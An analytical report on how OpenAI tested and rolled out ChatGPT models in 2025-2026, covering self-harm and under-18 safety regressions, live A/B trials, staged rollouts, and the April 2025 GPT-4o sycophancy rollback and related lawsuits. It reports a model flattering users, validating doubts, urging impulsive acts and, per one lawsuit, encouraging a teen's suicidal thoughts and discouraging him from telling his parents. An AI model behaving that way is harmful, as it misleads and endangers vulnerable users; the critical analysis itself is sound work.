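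OpenAI compared the new models with the June version. On the Production Benchmarks, it found Sol significantly worse on gore and sexual content and comparable in other categories. It also listed gore as an exception for Luna, though Luna scored higher on gore than its predecessor. For sexual content, OpenAI added a filter outside the model, meant to stop graphic material from reaching users.

The more serious regression was on self-harm. Sol did as well as the June version in single replies, but its failure rate in simulated conversations was 9.9 per cent, against 3.3 per cent for the June version. OpenAI acknowledged that the regression was statistically significant. The card would have shown no problem with self-harm without the simulated conversations. OpenAI went ahead with the switch because an online experiment with real users had not shown the same increase.

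These percentages are per reply, and a conversation contains many replies. If each reply failed independently, the chance of at least one failure in ten replies would be 29 per cent with the June version and 65 per cent with Sol. Real failures probably cluster, because one failure in a conversation tends to be followed by others. Fewer conversations would then contain a failure, but those that did would contain several.

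OpenAI uses "comparable" to mean that the difference was not statistically significant, which can happen because two models are equally safe or because the test was too small. On emotional reliance, Sol's failure rate was 3.9 per cent and the June version's was 1.1 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size, OpenAI would need about 480 independent replies from each model, and replies from the same conversation are not independent. OpenAI does not report in the card how many replies it used.

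Whether Sol looks like an improvement depends heavily on which earlier version it is compared with. On self-harm in long conversations, it did worse than the June version but better than every earlier version in the table. A user returning for the first time since March would have found a safer assistant, while someone who had used it daily through July would have lost some of the protection added in June.

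The table also shows a regression at the previous switch. GPT-5.5 Instant, which became everyone's default on 5 May, scored lower than GPT-5.3 Instant on gore and both kinds of sexual content. An update later that month raised the scores to 0.797 for gore and about 0.99 for the other two. The default model was therefore probably weaker in these categories than the one it had replaced for part of May, at least before filters.

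For most other purposes, the August models were an improvement. On difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, Luna's factual error rate was more than 60 per cent lower than that of GPT-5.5 Instant, which supports OpenAI's claim that free users got a better model. The health results are less clear than OpenAI's summary, which reports that Luna improved on every evaluation. On HealthBench, OpenAI's main set of health questions, Luna scored 53.3 and GPT-5.5 Instant 51.4 after OpenAI adjusted the scores to favour shorter answers. Before the adjustment, Luna scored 50.7 and GPT-5.5 Instant 50.9. Luna's answers were therefore useful mainly for being shorter, as their quality was about the same. On the harder HealthBench questions, Luna scored higher both before and after the adjustment.

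### The first tests for under-18s

The August card was also the first in which OpenAI published separate scores for users under 18. Its policies for teenagers are stricter than those for adults on subjects such as sexual content, eating disorders and emotional reliance, so a reply can pass the adult test and fail the one for teenagers. For example, a model must not take part in romantic role play with a teenager or present itself as a substitute for real relationships.

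| Under-18 not_unsafe score | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 | 0.810 |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 0.725 | 0.865 | 0.857 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 | 0.867 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |

Before the switch, GPT-5.5 Instant did worst on eating disorders, where it failed more than a third of the hard cases. Both new models failed about 19 per cent. They also did much better on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities, such as risky online challenges.

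OpenAI called the results broadly comparable with those of the GPT-5.5 versions and reported no statistically significant differences, which is hard to reconcile with a gain of 17 points. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, a gain of that size would not be significant only if the test had fewer than about 50 independent cases. Either the test was very small, or OpenAI was referring only to the categories where scores hardly changed. The card doesn't give the number of cases, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

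### October 2026: GPT-6 Luna and teenagers

Two months later, free users moved from GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-6 Luna. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users, Adds New 'Intelligent UI'*, OpenAI's announcement stressed that GPT-6 resisted attempts to bypass its safety training better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless requests. For details, the company referred readers to its system card, listed on its *Deployment safety* page as *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna: October 2026 update*.

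In that card, Luna's under-18 score for emotional reliance fell from 0.927 to 0.734, and its score for sexual content fell from 0.984 to 0.904. The change is easier to see as failures:

| Under-18 test | GPT-5.6 Luna failed | GPT-6 Luna failed | Increase | Share of GPT-6 Luna's failures behind the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 7.3% | 26.6% | 3.6 times | 73% |
| Sexual content | 1.6% | 9.6% | 6 times | 83% |

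The fall on emotional reliance is unlikely to be due to chance, because two equally good models would rarely differ that much even on a test with 50 cases. The evidence is a little weaker for sexual content, where OpenAI would need about 60 cases to rule out chance at the same threshold.

No one could have used the GPT-6 name to predict Luna's fall either. In September, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra kept to age-appropriate limits more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol. Luna is a separate, smaller model in the same family as Astra, and Astra's results did not carry over to it.

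One of OpenAI's replies was that the grader was oversensitive, meaning that it marked acceptable responses as failures. Graders do make this mistake, and it is plausible in tests of emotional reliance, because a warm response is hard to distinguish from one that encourages dependence. But an oversensitive grader should also have marked down the old model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which failed on only 7.3 per cent of the cases. The grader therefore cannot have wrongly flagged much more than 7.3 per cent of that model's acceptable responses. If it was equally strict with GPT-6 Luna, false alarms explain only part of the new model's 26.6 per cent failure rate, and about 21 per cent of its responses did break the policy.

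Grader error could explain the whole fall only if 73 per cent of the replies flagged from GPT-6 Luna were false alarms. That could happen if OpenAI changed the grader between August and October, or if GPT-6 Luna writes in a style that the grader wrongly flags. Clinicians could check by reading a sample of flagged replies from both models without knowing which model wrote each one. Until someone publishes such a check, grader error remains a possible partial explanation.

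OpenAI also pointed to an additional classifier for teenagers. The classifier can limit the consequences of the fall but cannot explain it, because OpenAI tests the model with its safeguards switched off. To bring failures on sexual content back to their August level, the classifier would have to catch 83 per cent of them. That seems achievable, since a program can usually recognise explicit text from a single message. Engadget noted that Common Sense Media's testers, who worked with earlier models, found that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role play with teen accounts.

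Emotional reliance is harder to detect, because a sentence such as "I'm always here for you" may be harmless in one conversation but harmful to a lonely teenager who hears it every night. A classifier that judges messages one at a time will miss much of this harm, and one that interrupts often may cut off a teenager who has nobody else to talk to.

The classifier also depends on the system identifying which users are teenagers. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users* reported that Common Sense Media's testers sent 982 prompts from accounts registered to adults, mentioning homework and middle school and sometimes stating that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their age but did not move the accounts to the teen settings. That test took place before GPT-6, but age prediction is separate from the model, so a new model does not fix it. If the system recognised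 80 per cent of teenagers and the classifier caught 90 per cent of bad replies to them, together they would stop 72 per cent of bad replies to teenagers. That is slightly below what OpenAI would need for emotional reliance and well below what it would need for sexual content.

OpenAI also said, correctly, that the scores do not estimate ordinary use. They do not mean that a quarter of teenagers' conversations with GPT-6 Luna go wrong, and the true share may be very small. But OpenAI tested the old model on hard cases too, so their difficulty explains why failures are common on the test, not why they became more common after the switch. If failures in everyday conversations rose by a similar proportion, a failure that affected one teenager in 10,000 each week would affect three or four.

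GPT-6.2's better results with teenagers in November suggest that at least part of the regression was real, though those results did not cover Luna. If OpenAI graded GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 in the same way, the gap between them must come from their responses, but a change in style that suited the grader better could account for some of it.

### The update of 29 October

OpenAI changed GPT-6 Luna again on 29 October to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) summarised the system card addendum that OpenAI published that day. The new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, but fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna. Its health scores also fell. The table includes the August results for comparison, but these come from a separate card and may not have used exactly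 the same method.

| Score out of 100 | GPT-5.6 Luna, August | GPT-6 Luna, 7 October | GPT-6 Luna, 29 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 53.3 | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 28.7 | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.8 | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 44.1 | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | – | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The three-point drop on MentalHealthBench, OpenAI's test of responses to mental health problems, is probably not due to chance. The standard error, a measure of how much a score varies by chance, was about 0.97 for the new version. If the earlier version's was similar, a gap this large would arise by chance in about one in 40 comparisons of equally good models. Shorter answers alone are unlikely to explain the drop. Answers on HealthBench became about 12 per cent shorter, which leaves less room for a warning or a follow-up question, but OpenAI had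 already adjusted the HealthBench scores for length.

Infobae reports no new under-18 scores and describes the safeguards as unchanged, so there is no evidence that the update reversed the drop in the emotional reliance score. Less flattery might help a teenager who is becoming attached to the assistant, but the lower mental health score is a reason not to assume so. According to Infobae, the news site Mixed pointed out that OpenAI's release note included no comparative results on flattery. OpenAI therefore gave free users the update after publishing measurements of its drawbacks but not of its main intended benefit.

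OpenAI says it tests models without safeguards to make sure their underlying behaviour meets its "safety bar", but the August card does not give the score required. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.734 on emotional reliance and became the default for free users, so either the bar is no higher than that, or OpenAI accepted a score below it because it relied on a filter or doubted the grader.

### A free default rated High

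OpenAI does publish thresholds for the most extreme risks. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm, covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model counts as High, the level below Critical, in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. It counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes an obstacle to large-scale attacks, for example by automatically finding and exploiting important vulnerabilities.

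OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the July card for the whole family, rated Luna High in both areas. In August, a retuned version with the same ratings became the default for Free and Go users. GPT-6 Luna is rated High too, and Infobae reported that the 29 October version also serves people who use ChatGPT without logging in.

The rating describes what the model could do without its protections. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the web edition of the August card, gives the evidence. In biology, OpenAI ran four tests of the practical laboratory knowledge that a novice lacks, and Luna exceeded the threshold on three. On one, a set of 60 questions about tricks of the trade and faulty experiments, it scored 82.97 per cent against a threshold of 80. OpenAI counted every refusal on that test as a correct answer to avoid underestimating the model.

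The case for rating Luna High in cybersecurity is weaker. Luna passed the threshold on a set of competition puzzles but fell short on a test of attacking real web applications. It completed 8 of 13 attack scenarios in simulated company networks, while the older GPT-5.3 Codex completed 10. OpenAI still rated Luna High, which is the cautious choice. OpenAI ran these tests on near-final versions of the models and added no further cyber training before release.

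The rating means that the safety of free users and everyone else depends on the protections around a capable model. Luna is trained to refuse harmful requests, and OpenAI adds monitoring, restricted access to some functions, and action against accounts that break the rules. Without those added protections, 93.7 per cent of Luna's replies to the most severe biology prompts were safe, so monitoring has to catch the rest. Unlimited text chats also give a persistent person more attempts. Banning an account deters a paying subscriber more than someone who can open a new free account in minutes, and it does little against someone who never logged in.

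Still, being the default matters less for this kind of risk than for the others in this section. A teenager in distress gets whichever model OpenAI has chosen, but someone who wants to build a weapon will look for the most capable model available, and a subscription to Sol costs $20 a month. Making Luna free mainly makes misuse cheaper and harder to trace. It also gives people who defend computer systems a stronger tool, and OpenAI's tests suggested that the GPT-5.6 models were better at finding and repairing weaknesses than at completing attacks on well-protected targets.

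## Trials on live users and staged rollouts

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 although the model had done worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm. The company relied on an A/B test, in which some ChatGPT users had already been talking to the new model and OpenAI had seen no rise in bad responses. A live test can catch faults that a simulation misses, because real people bring their own problems and react in their own ways. But its results are easy to misread, especially when the harm is rare.

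### How a live experiment works

The provider randomly assigns accounts to the old or new model and normally keeps each account in the same group until the trial ends. If it assigned individual messages instead, users would talk to both models, and the provider couldn't tell which one a user was becoming dependent on. Random assignment makes the groups alike in age, mood and everything else, apart from chance differences. Any difference in outcomes beyond chance therefore comes from the switch, though not necessarily from the model, since the new group may also have received a new interface or more reasoning time.

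Some measures record whether people like the result: thumbs up or down, choices between two answers, and how many users return the next day or week. Others record bad behaviour, using automated tools that flag messages that appear to break the provider's rules and classifiers that find conversations with signs of a crisis and count the inadequate responses.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives the fullest description of the safety measures. During its A/B tests, the company estimated how often the new models gave undesired responses in conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and suicide. It warned that the estimates had wide error bars, because such responses are extremely rare and the tests were relatively small. OpenAI repeats the measurements to make them more precise, but only after launch, when the new model is already in general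 use. It may then add protections, such as routing some conversations to a safer model.

A stopping rule fixes in advance how long the experiment runs and what result ends it early. Without one, a team can check the figures every day and stop when they look good. If two models are equally good and the team checks five times at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is about 14 per cent. For safety, a worrying rise in flags justifies stopping at once, even on weak evidence, but the team should wait for the planned end before accepting a reassuring result. OpenAI did not give the stopping rule, size or length of its August experiment.

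### Why people may prefer a less safe model

The person who rates a response often cannot tell whether it was safe. When OpenAI replaced GPT-5.2 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it wanted fewer needless refusals and less moralising. In OpenAI's example, a user asked for help with long-distance archery, and the old model offered to explain the physics but refused to do calculations for hitting a real target. Most people who ask this are presumably archers, who will prefer a model that just answers.

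OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the new model's not_unsafe score fell from 0.926 to 0.866 on sexual content and from 0.923 to 0.895 on self-harm. The model also did about 10 per cent worse at judging when to ask for more information before referring someone in a medical emergency. A user who gets a smooth answer in that situation has no reason to press thumbs down. The model's score on non-violent crime rose from 0.832 to 0.921, so refusing less did not make it worse in every category.

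Averages also hide how a new model affects the few users at risk. Suppose the old model satisfied 80 per cent of all users, and the new one satisfies 81 per cent of them except for the 0.15 per cent who show signs of suicidal planning, none of whom it satisfies. Overall satisfaction would still rise by almost 0.9 percentage points.

Return visits are even harder to interpret, since people may come back because the assistant helped them or because they have come to depend on it. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered users had done well in A/B tests.

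Speed can mislead in a similar way. OpenAI said it shortened reasoning times in January 2026 because users preferred faster responses, and it shortened them again for the Standard setting on 3 February after further testing. Users rarely notice a skipped check the way they notice a wait. A provider therefore needs to set limits on its safety metrics that apply however much ratings improve.

### Experiments without specific consent

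Users in a live trial generally do not know they are in it. Medical researchers ask patients for consent before trying a new treatment on them, and it is hard to see why a technology company should have more freedom with people in a suicidal crisis. Terms of service are a poor substitute because few people read them and they offer no way to decline a particular test.

Defenders of live experiments can reply that users never agreed to the switch either. A provider that skips the experiment is still trying an unfamiliar model on people, but on everyone and without a comparison group. Suppose the new model gives a bad response to one more in every hundred users who show signs of suicidal planning. At ChatGPT's October 2026 size, an experiment on 1 per cent of users would produce about 180 extra bad responses a week, compared with 18,000 after a full switch.

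This reply works only if the provider intends to switch and has first tested what it can offline. It does not justify an experiment on how to keep people talking longer. It is also weaker when the provider already knows of a fault. If OpenAI had seen Sol's self-harm score before the August experiment began, it exposed participants to a risk that it had measured and they had not heard about.

Asking each user for consent first would cause other problems. Volunteers differ from other users, and someone who knows that a company is studying suicidal conversations may not speak freely. Excluding teenagers and people in crisis would protect them for a few weeks, but then they would get a model that nobody had tested on people like them. A provider could at least let users opt out of all experiments in advance, and have someone outside the product team approve any that involve people in crisis.

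OpenAI can also do part of the testing without exposing users to the new model. Its July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 described a method called deployment simulation. OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5 from users who let it use their data to improve its models. It removed the last response from each, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one, and graded the results automatically. On this basis, OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of responses and that disallowed mental health responses would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 per cent. To check the method, it had GPT-5.5 redo its own conversations and compared the results with the model's original responses. The rates differed by a median factor of 1.2.

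Because OpenAI sampled ordinary conversations, these percentages are closer to everyday failure rates than its scores on deliberately hard cases are. But no user replies to the new response, so the method cannot show how the conversation would have continued. The simulation may also miss a model's tendency to give in gradually to a persistent user, because GPT-5.5 wrote all the earlier responses.

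### The self-harm conflict of August 2026

In simulated conversations about self-harm, Sol failed three times as often as the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. In its live experiment, OpenAI observed no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. OpenAI released Sol and said it would investigate the disparity.

OpenAI had met such conflicts before. The table compares each model with the one it replaced.

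| Model | Offline tests | Live experiment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Slightly worse on mental health | Slightly better, low confidence |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, November 2025 | Slightly worse on emotional reliance | Better, high confidence |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | Worse on self-harm, both in single replies (0.923 to 0.895) and in simulated conversations (0.920 to 0.911) | No increase in bad responses on self-harm |
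| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Lower on emotional reliance (0.995 to 0.963), not statistically significant | No increase in bad responses |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Worse on self-harm in simulated conversations (0.967 to 0.901), statistically significant | No increase in bad responses |

In March, OpenAI promised to investigate these disparities. It repeated the promise in the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and again, in almost the same words, in August, without reporting what it had found in the meantime. The two kinds of test sometimes agree. GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI also released, did worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance both offline and live, although the live result had low statistical confidence.

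The August conflict may have arisen because the simulated user keeps pushing for a bad response, which most people in distress probably do not do. Sol may be weaker only under pressure that rarely occurs. The live result for GPT-5.1 Thinking somewhat supports this explanation, because real users got better responses from a model that had scored slightly worse offline. OpenAI could check by comparing the models only in long live conversations where the user kept pressing. If Sol did worse there, the danger seen in the simulations would be real for a small group of people.

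The live experiment may also have produced too few bad responses for a useful comparison. Suppose OpenAI found five in each of two equally large groups. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the new model's true rate could still be anywhere from about 0.3 to 3.5 times the old one, a range that includes the tripling in the simulation. With a hundred bad responses in each group, OpenAI could rule out an increase of more than about a third.

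At 2 bad responses in 10,000, the rate OpenAI forecast for mental health in July, each group would need half a million responses, a small number for ChatGPT, to include a hundred bad ones. Rarity alone would therefore explain the conflict only if the experiment was very small or bad responses about self-harm are much rarer than that. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the number of bad responses in each group and the size of each group.

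A monitor that misses most bad responses would also show no increase. It might detect instructions for self-harm but miss a reply that gently agrees with a user that life is pointless. OpenAI could easily test this by running its live monitor over the replies that failed in the simulation. If the monitor flagged few of them, the live result would be weak evidence of safety. Clinicians could then read a random sample of crisis conversations from both groups, including those the monitor did not flag, without knowing which model wrote the responses.

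Another difference is that OpenAI ran the simulations on the model alone, while ChatGPT has further safeguards. A classifier may have blocked some of Sol's bad replies, or a router may have sent difficult conversations to another model. In that case, users were no worse off, but their safety depended more on those safeguards working. To find out, OpenAI could repeat the simulations with the safeguards on, and count how many replies the safeguards blocked in each group of the live experiment.

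The two tests may not have covered the same version of the model. In the web edition of the GPT-5.3 card, OpenAI said it evaluated the version shipped on 26 February, but it gave no such date for the model in the August experiment. It also didn't say which reasoning settings the participants used, although it ran the simulations at the lowest one. A late change to the model, or many participants using longer reasoning, could explain part of the gap.

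If the simulations were unrealistically hard, the switch may have harmed nobody, but if the monitor was insensitive, many people in crisis may have got worse responses without OpenAI noticing. The published evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. OpenAI could have kept using the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant for conversations with signs of suicidal thinking until it understood why the simulations and the monitor disagreed. The older model makes more factual errors, and a router would have missed some of these conversations. Still, people in crisis would have got the model that scored better on self-harm, the area of Sol's most serious regression.

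### GPT-5.6 and the limits of a staged release

In a staged rollout, the provider gives the new model to a small share of users and expands access only after checking the results. The fault that causes 18,000 extra bad responses a week would cause about 2,000 over two weeks, instead of 36,000, if the model went to 1 per cent of users in the first week and 10 per cent in the second. The provider gets this benefit only if it finds the fault before the last stage.

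GPT-5.6 took 41 days to go from its first outside users to ChatGPT's default. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), a small group of trusted partners got access through the API and Codex on 26 June. OpenAI limited access at the US government's request and told the government who was taking part. The company did not want this procedure to become permanent, because it kept the models from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. The general release followed on 9 July, and OpenAI began changing the default on 6 August.

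The preview suited the risks OpenAI was most concerned about. The company wanted to know whether its safeguards against cyber and biological misuse would hold without blocking legitimate work. Professional users soon notice when a safeguard stops them doing their job, so even a small group can give useful feedback on blocked work. But the partners were not a random sample of ChatGPT's audience, and people who use a model for programming reveal little about how it treats a lonely teenager.

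Only some of what OpenAI learned after the July release applied to the new default in August, because that model was a different snapshot, retuned for everyday chat. The safeguards against cyber and biological misuse stayed the same, so most of what OpenAI had learned about attacks on them probably still applied. Its evidence about conversations with people in distress applied less well, because the retuning changed the length of the model's answers and how readily it corrected users.

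The deployment simulation had the same limitation. It forecast that the July version of Sol would give fewer bad mental health responses than GPT-5.5, but this forecast did not compare the August version with GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI had not run the simulation on Luna, the model that Free and Go users received.

### One day between paid and free users

In October 2026 the stages were much shorter. OKDIARIO's *ChatGPT ya está llevando GPT-6 gratis a todos* (2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that GPT-6 would reach the paid plans on 7 October and start reaching Free and Go users the next day. One day is long enough to notice an outage or a sudden surge in content flags, but too short to measure a small rise in a rare failure or to see whether people become dependent on the assistant.

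The rollout order was also of little use for testing. Subscribers got Sol and free users got Luna, so a day without trouble on Sol was weak evidence about Luna. Luna was the model whose score for emotional reliance with teenagers had fallen sharply in offline tests. OpenAI would have learned more by giving Luna to a random 1 per cent of free users for two weeks.

Both models were already in use elsewhere. Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) reported on 23 September that paying users had them in Work and Codex, and that Free and Go users could use Luna in the desktop app, though not yet in ordinary chat. But OpenAI optimised the October chat models for everyday conversation and left those in Work and Codex unchanged, so the earlier use was again only partial evidence.

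Help Net Security reported that the reason for the phased rollout in September was service stability. Gradual release keeps servers from being overwhelmed even if no one uses the time to look for safety problems, so a staged release does not by itself show that the provider checked safety between stages.

### The o4-mini rollback

Monitoring after release caught a fault in June 2025. OpenAI had introduced a new snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model that was not ChatGPT's default, to improve the length of its responses. On 6 June, less than a week later, it announced that it was rolling the snapshot back because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags.

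OpenAI had meant to change only the length of responses, so a team that tested only for that could easily have missed the problem. Monitoring detected it, and the company acted within days.

OpenAI did not publish how large the increase was, what kind of content the tools flagged, or how many of the flags were correct. If the new responses were longer, the extra text could explain part of the increase. Reverting the change was still sensible, since users lost little by waiting for responses of a better length.

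Content flags work best for faults that a classifier can recognise in a single message, such as explicit sexual text. They are less likely to reveal flattery or growing dependence, because each message may look harmless. The o4-mini case is therefore good evidence that monitoring can catch some regressions quickly, though only weak evidence that it would have caught a problem like the one in Sol's simulated self-harm conversations.

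### What a rollback needs

To return to an old model quickly, a provider has to keep it in service, with machines to run it and safeguards that work with it, rather than just store a copy. A sunset period, during which users can still select the old model, helps keep it ready. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that o3 would remain in ChatGPT for another 90 days and GPT-4.5 for another 30. It was retiring them to serve its newer models better, so keeping a fallback competes with newer models for computing capacity.

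A model that runs for a few subscribers is not necessarily ready to serve everyone. During a rollback, the provider can move machines from the new model to the old one, but this works smoothly only if the old model needs no more machines than the new one. In August, OpenAI introduced Luna to free users and promised them unlimited text chats from the following week. If GPT-5.5 Instant cost more to run than Luna, returning to it might have meant bringing back message limits.

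New features also make a rollback harder. Returning from GPT-6 to GPT-5.6 could remove Intelligent UI's charts and buttons, and the older model might not be able to fully continue some conversations people had started with GPT-6.

A provider also needs a trigger for rollback, preferably a number chosen before release, such as a 20 per cent rise in confirmed bad responses about self-harm. After a launch, the people involved have reasons to wait for one more day of data. The trigger has to reflect how much the figures normally vary, or ordinary fluctuations would force needless rollbacks. OpenAI named no threshold when it rolled back o4-mini or when it promised to keep monitoring Sol.

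Someone must also have the authority to act on the trigger, including at night and on weekends. If that person first has to persuade the team that launched the model, the provider may lose the time it gained by monitoring. OpenAI's note on o4-mini does not identify who made the decision.

A provider can sometimes undo just part of a switch, by sending sensitive conversations back to the old model or by restoring a single setting. OpenAI restored a setting in February 2026, after it had shortened the Extended reasoning time by mistake. Although this was about as simple as a rollback can be, it came 25 days after the error.

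## Incident reports: updates that went wrong

OpenAI's best-known rollback was in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. It later published two accounts of what went wrong, and reporters and plaintiffs have since added details.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and about 500 million people used the assistant each week. Many noticed the flattery at once. In the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported that when one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The update also had more dangerous effects. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, OpenAI acknowledged that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and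 urged them to act on impulse.

The problem came from training. OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good responses. Then it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. OpenAI combines several sources of scores, which it calls reward signals. They measure, for instance, whether a response is correct, safe, and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for model behaviour.

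The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless on their own can add up to a harmful one, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.4 with users, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the main signal carries 80 per cent of the weight and the users' score carries the rest, the honest answer wins by 0.88 to 0.74. Cutting the main signal's weight to 70 per cent does no damage, because the honest answer still wins by 0.82 to 0.76. After a second cut of the same size, to 60 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.78 to 0.76.

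*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, explains the mistake more simply, saying that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about one response, and people may enjoy praise for a plan they later regret.

### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Offline tests of behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of A/B test users seemed to like the new version.

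Before each launch, OpenAI's staff talk to the new model at length in sessions they call "vibe checks". The only warning about this update came from these sessions, where some testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted its quantitative results over their impression and launched the update. A week later, it said this was "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reported that OpenAI had built many candidate versions and tested the best few on users. Users preferred the responses of the winning version, known internally as HH, and those who had it were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. Model Behavior, the team responsible for the assistant's tone, objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

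That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both could be accurate if the team discussed the problem in Slack but did not name it in the formal test results. The difference matters because ignoring a vague unease is easier to excuse than ignoring a specific warning from the responsible team. Sycophancy was also a known fault. Anthropic, the rival company that makes Claude, had built a test for it in 2022.

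### A rollback to another flattering version

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It monitored early usage and complaints over the weekend, then changed the system prompt late on Sunday night, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. The episode lasted about five days from the first release to the end of the rollback.

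The restored version, GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described it as more balanced, which it probably was compared with HH, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that GG was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering. OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because that would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

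The rollback removed the worst version after days, but it returned hundreds of millions of people to one with a milder, less conspicuous form of the same fault. That version lasted months, as OpenAI's release notes list no further retraining of GPT-4o before GPT-5 replaced it as the default in August.

OpenAI could not easily see GG's effects on users because its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. One of the first signs of trouble had come in March, before HH existed, when people emailed Altman and other executives about extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT, which they said understood them as nobody else did.

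### What became of the promised reforms

OpenAI promised a series of changes in its two accounts. Its later documents and decisions show what happened to most of them.

| Promise of April and May 2025 | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Block a launch over bad behaviour, even if A/B tests look good | Doubtful: OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 despite a significant regression on self-harm |
| Add sycophancy tests to the launch process | OpenAI made emotional reliance a standard safety test in October 2025, but its release notes up to May 2026 give no sycophancy scores |
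| Offer opt-in "alpha" tests in some cases | The release notes up to May 2026 mention none for a new chat default |
| Announce even subtle updates | Largely kept: a note of March 2026 covers a change to the teasing phrases at the end of GPT-5.3 Instant's responses |
| List the known limitations of each update | Kept for a voice update in June 2025, but missing from the 2026 notes on the Instant models |
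| Let users choose between personalities | Kept by autumn 2025 |
| Seek broader public input on default behaviour | Partly kept: OpenAI used public input in its September 2025 revision of the Model Spec |

The most important promise, to block launches, covered hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, so a regression on self-harm, which OpenAI already treated as a safety matter, falls outside its exact wording. But with Sol, OpenAI faced the same kind of choice as with HH, between a bad sign before launch and a reassuring A/B test, and it again followed the A/B test. The evidence against Sol was stronger than the evidence against HH because it came from a statistically significant measurement rather than testers' impressions. The evidence for Sol was also stronger, because its 2026 A/B test counted bad responses about self-harm, whereas HH's 2025 test mainly recorded what people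 liked.

OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it trains on feedback. Outsiders cannot check this without seeing how much weight each feedback signal gets. Commercial pressure did not ease. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Such a target gives a product team a reason to prefer the version that brings people back, although it is not itself a reward signal.

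### What the GPT-4o lawsuits allege

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam, a 16-year-old in California who had killed himself that April. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, told him about methods and dissuaded him from telling his parents. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the assistant had periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from confiding in his family.

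Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) listed the claims as wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. Under strict product liability, a maker can owe damages for a defective product even if it was not careless. According to the complaint, OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way.

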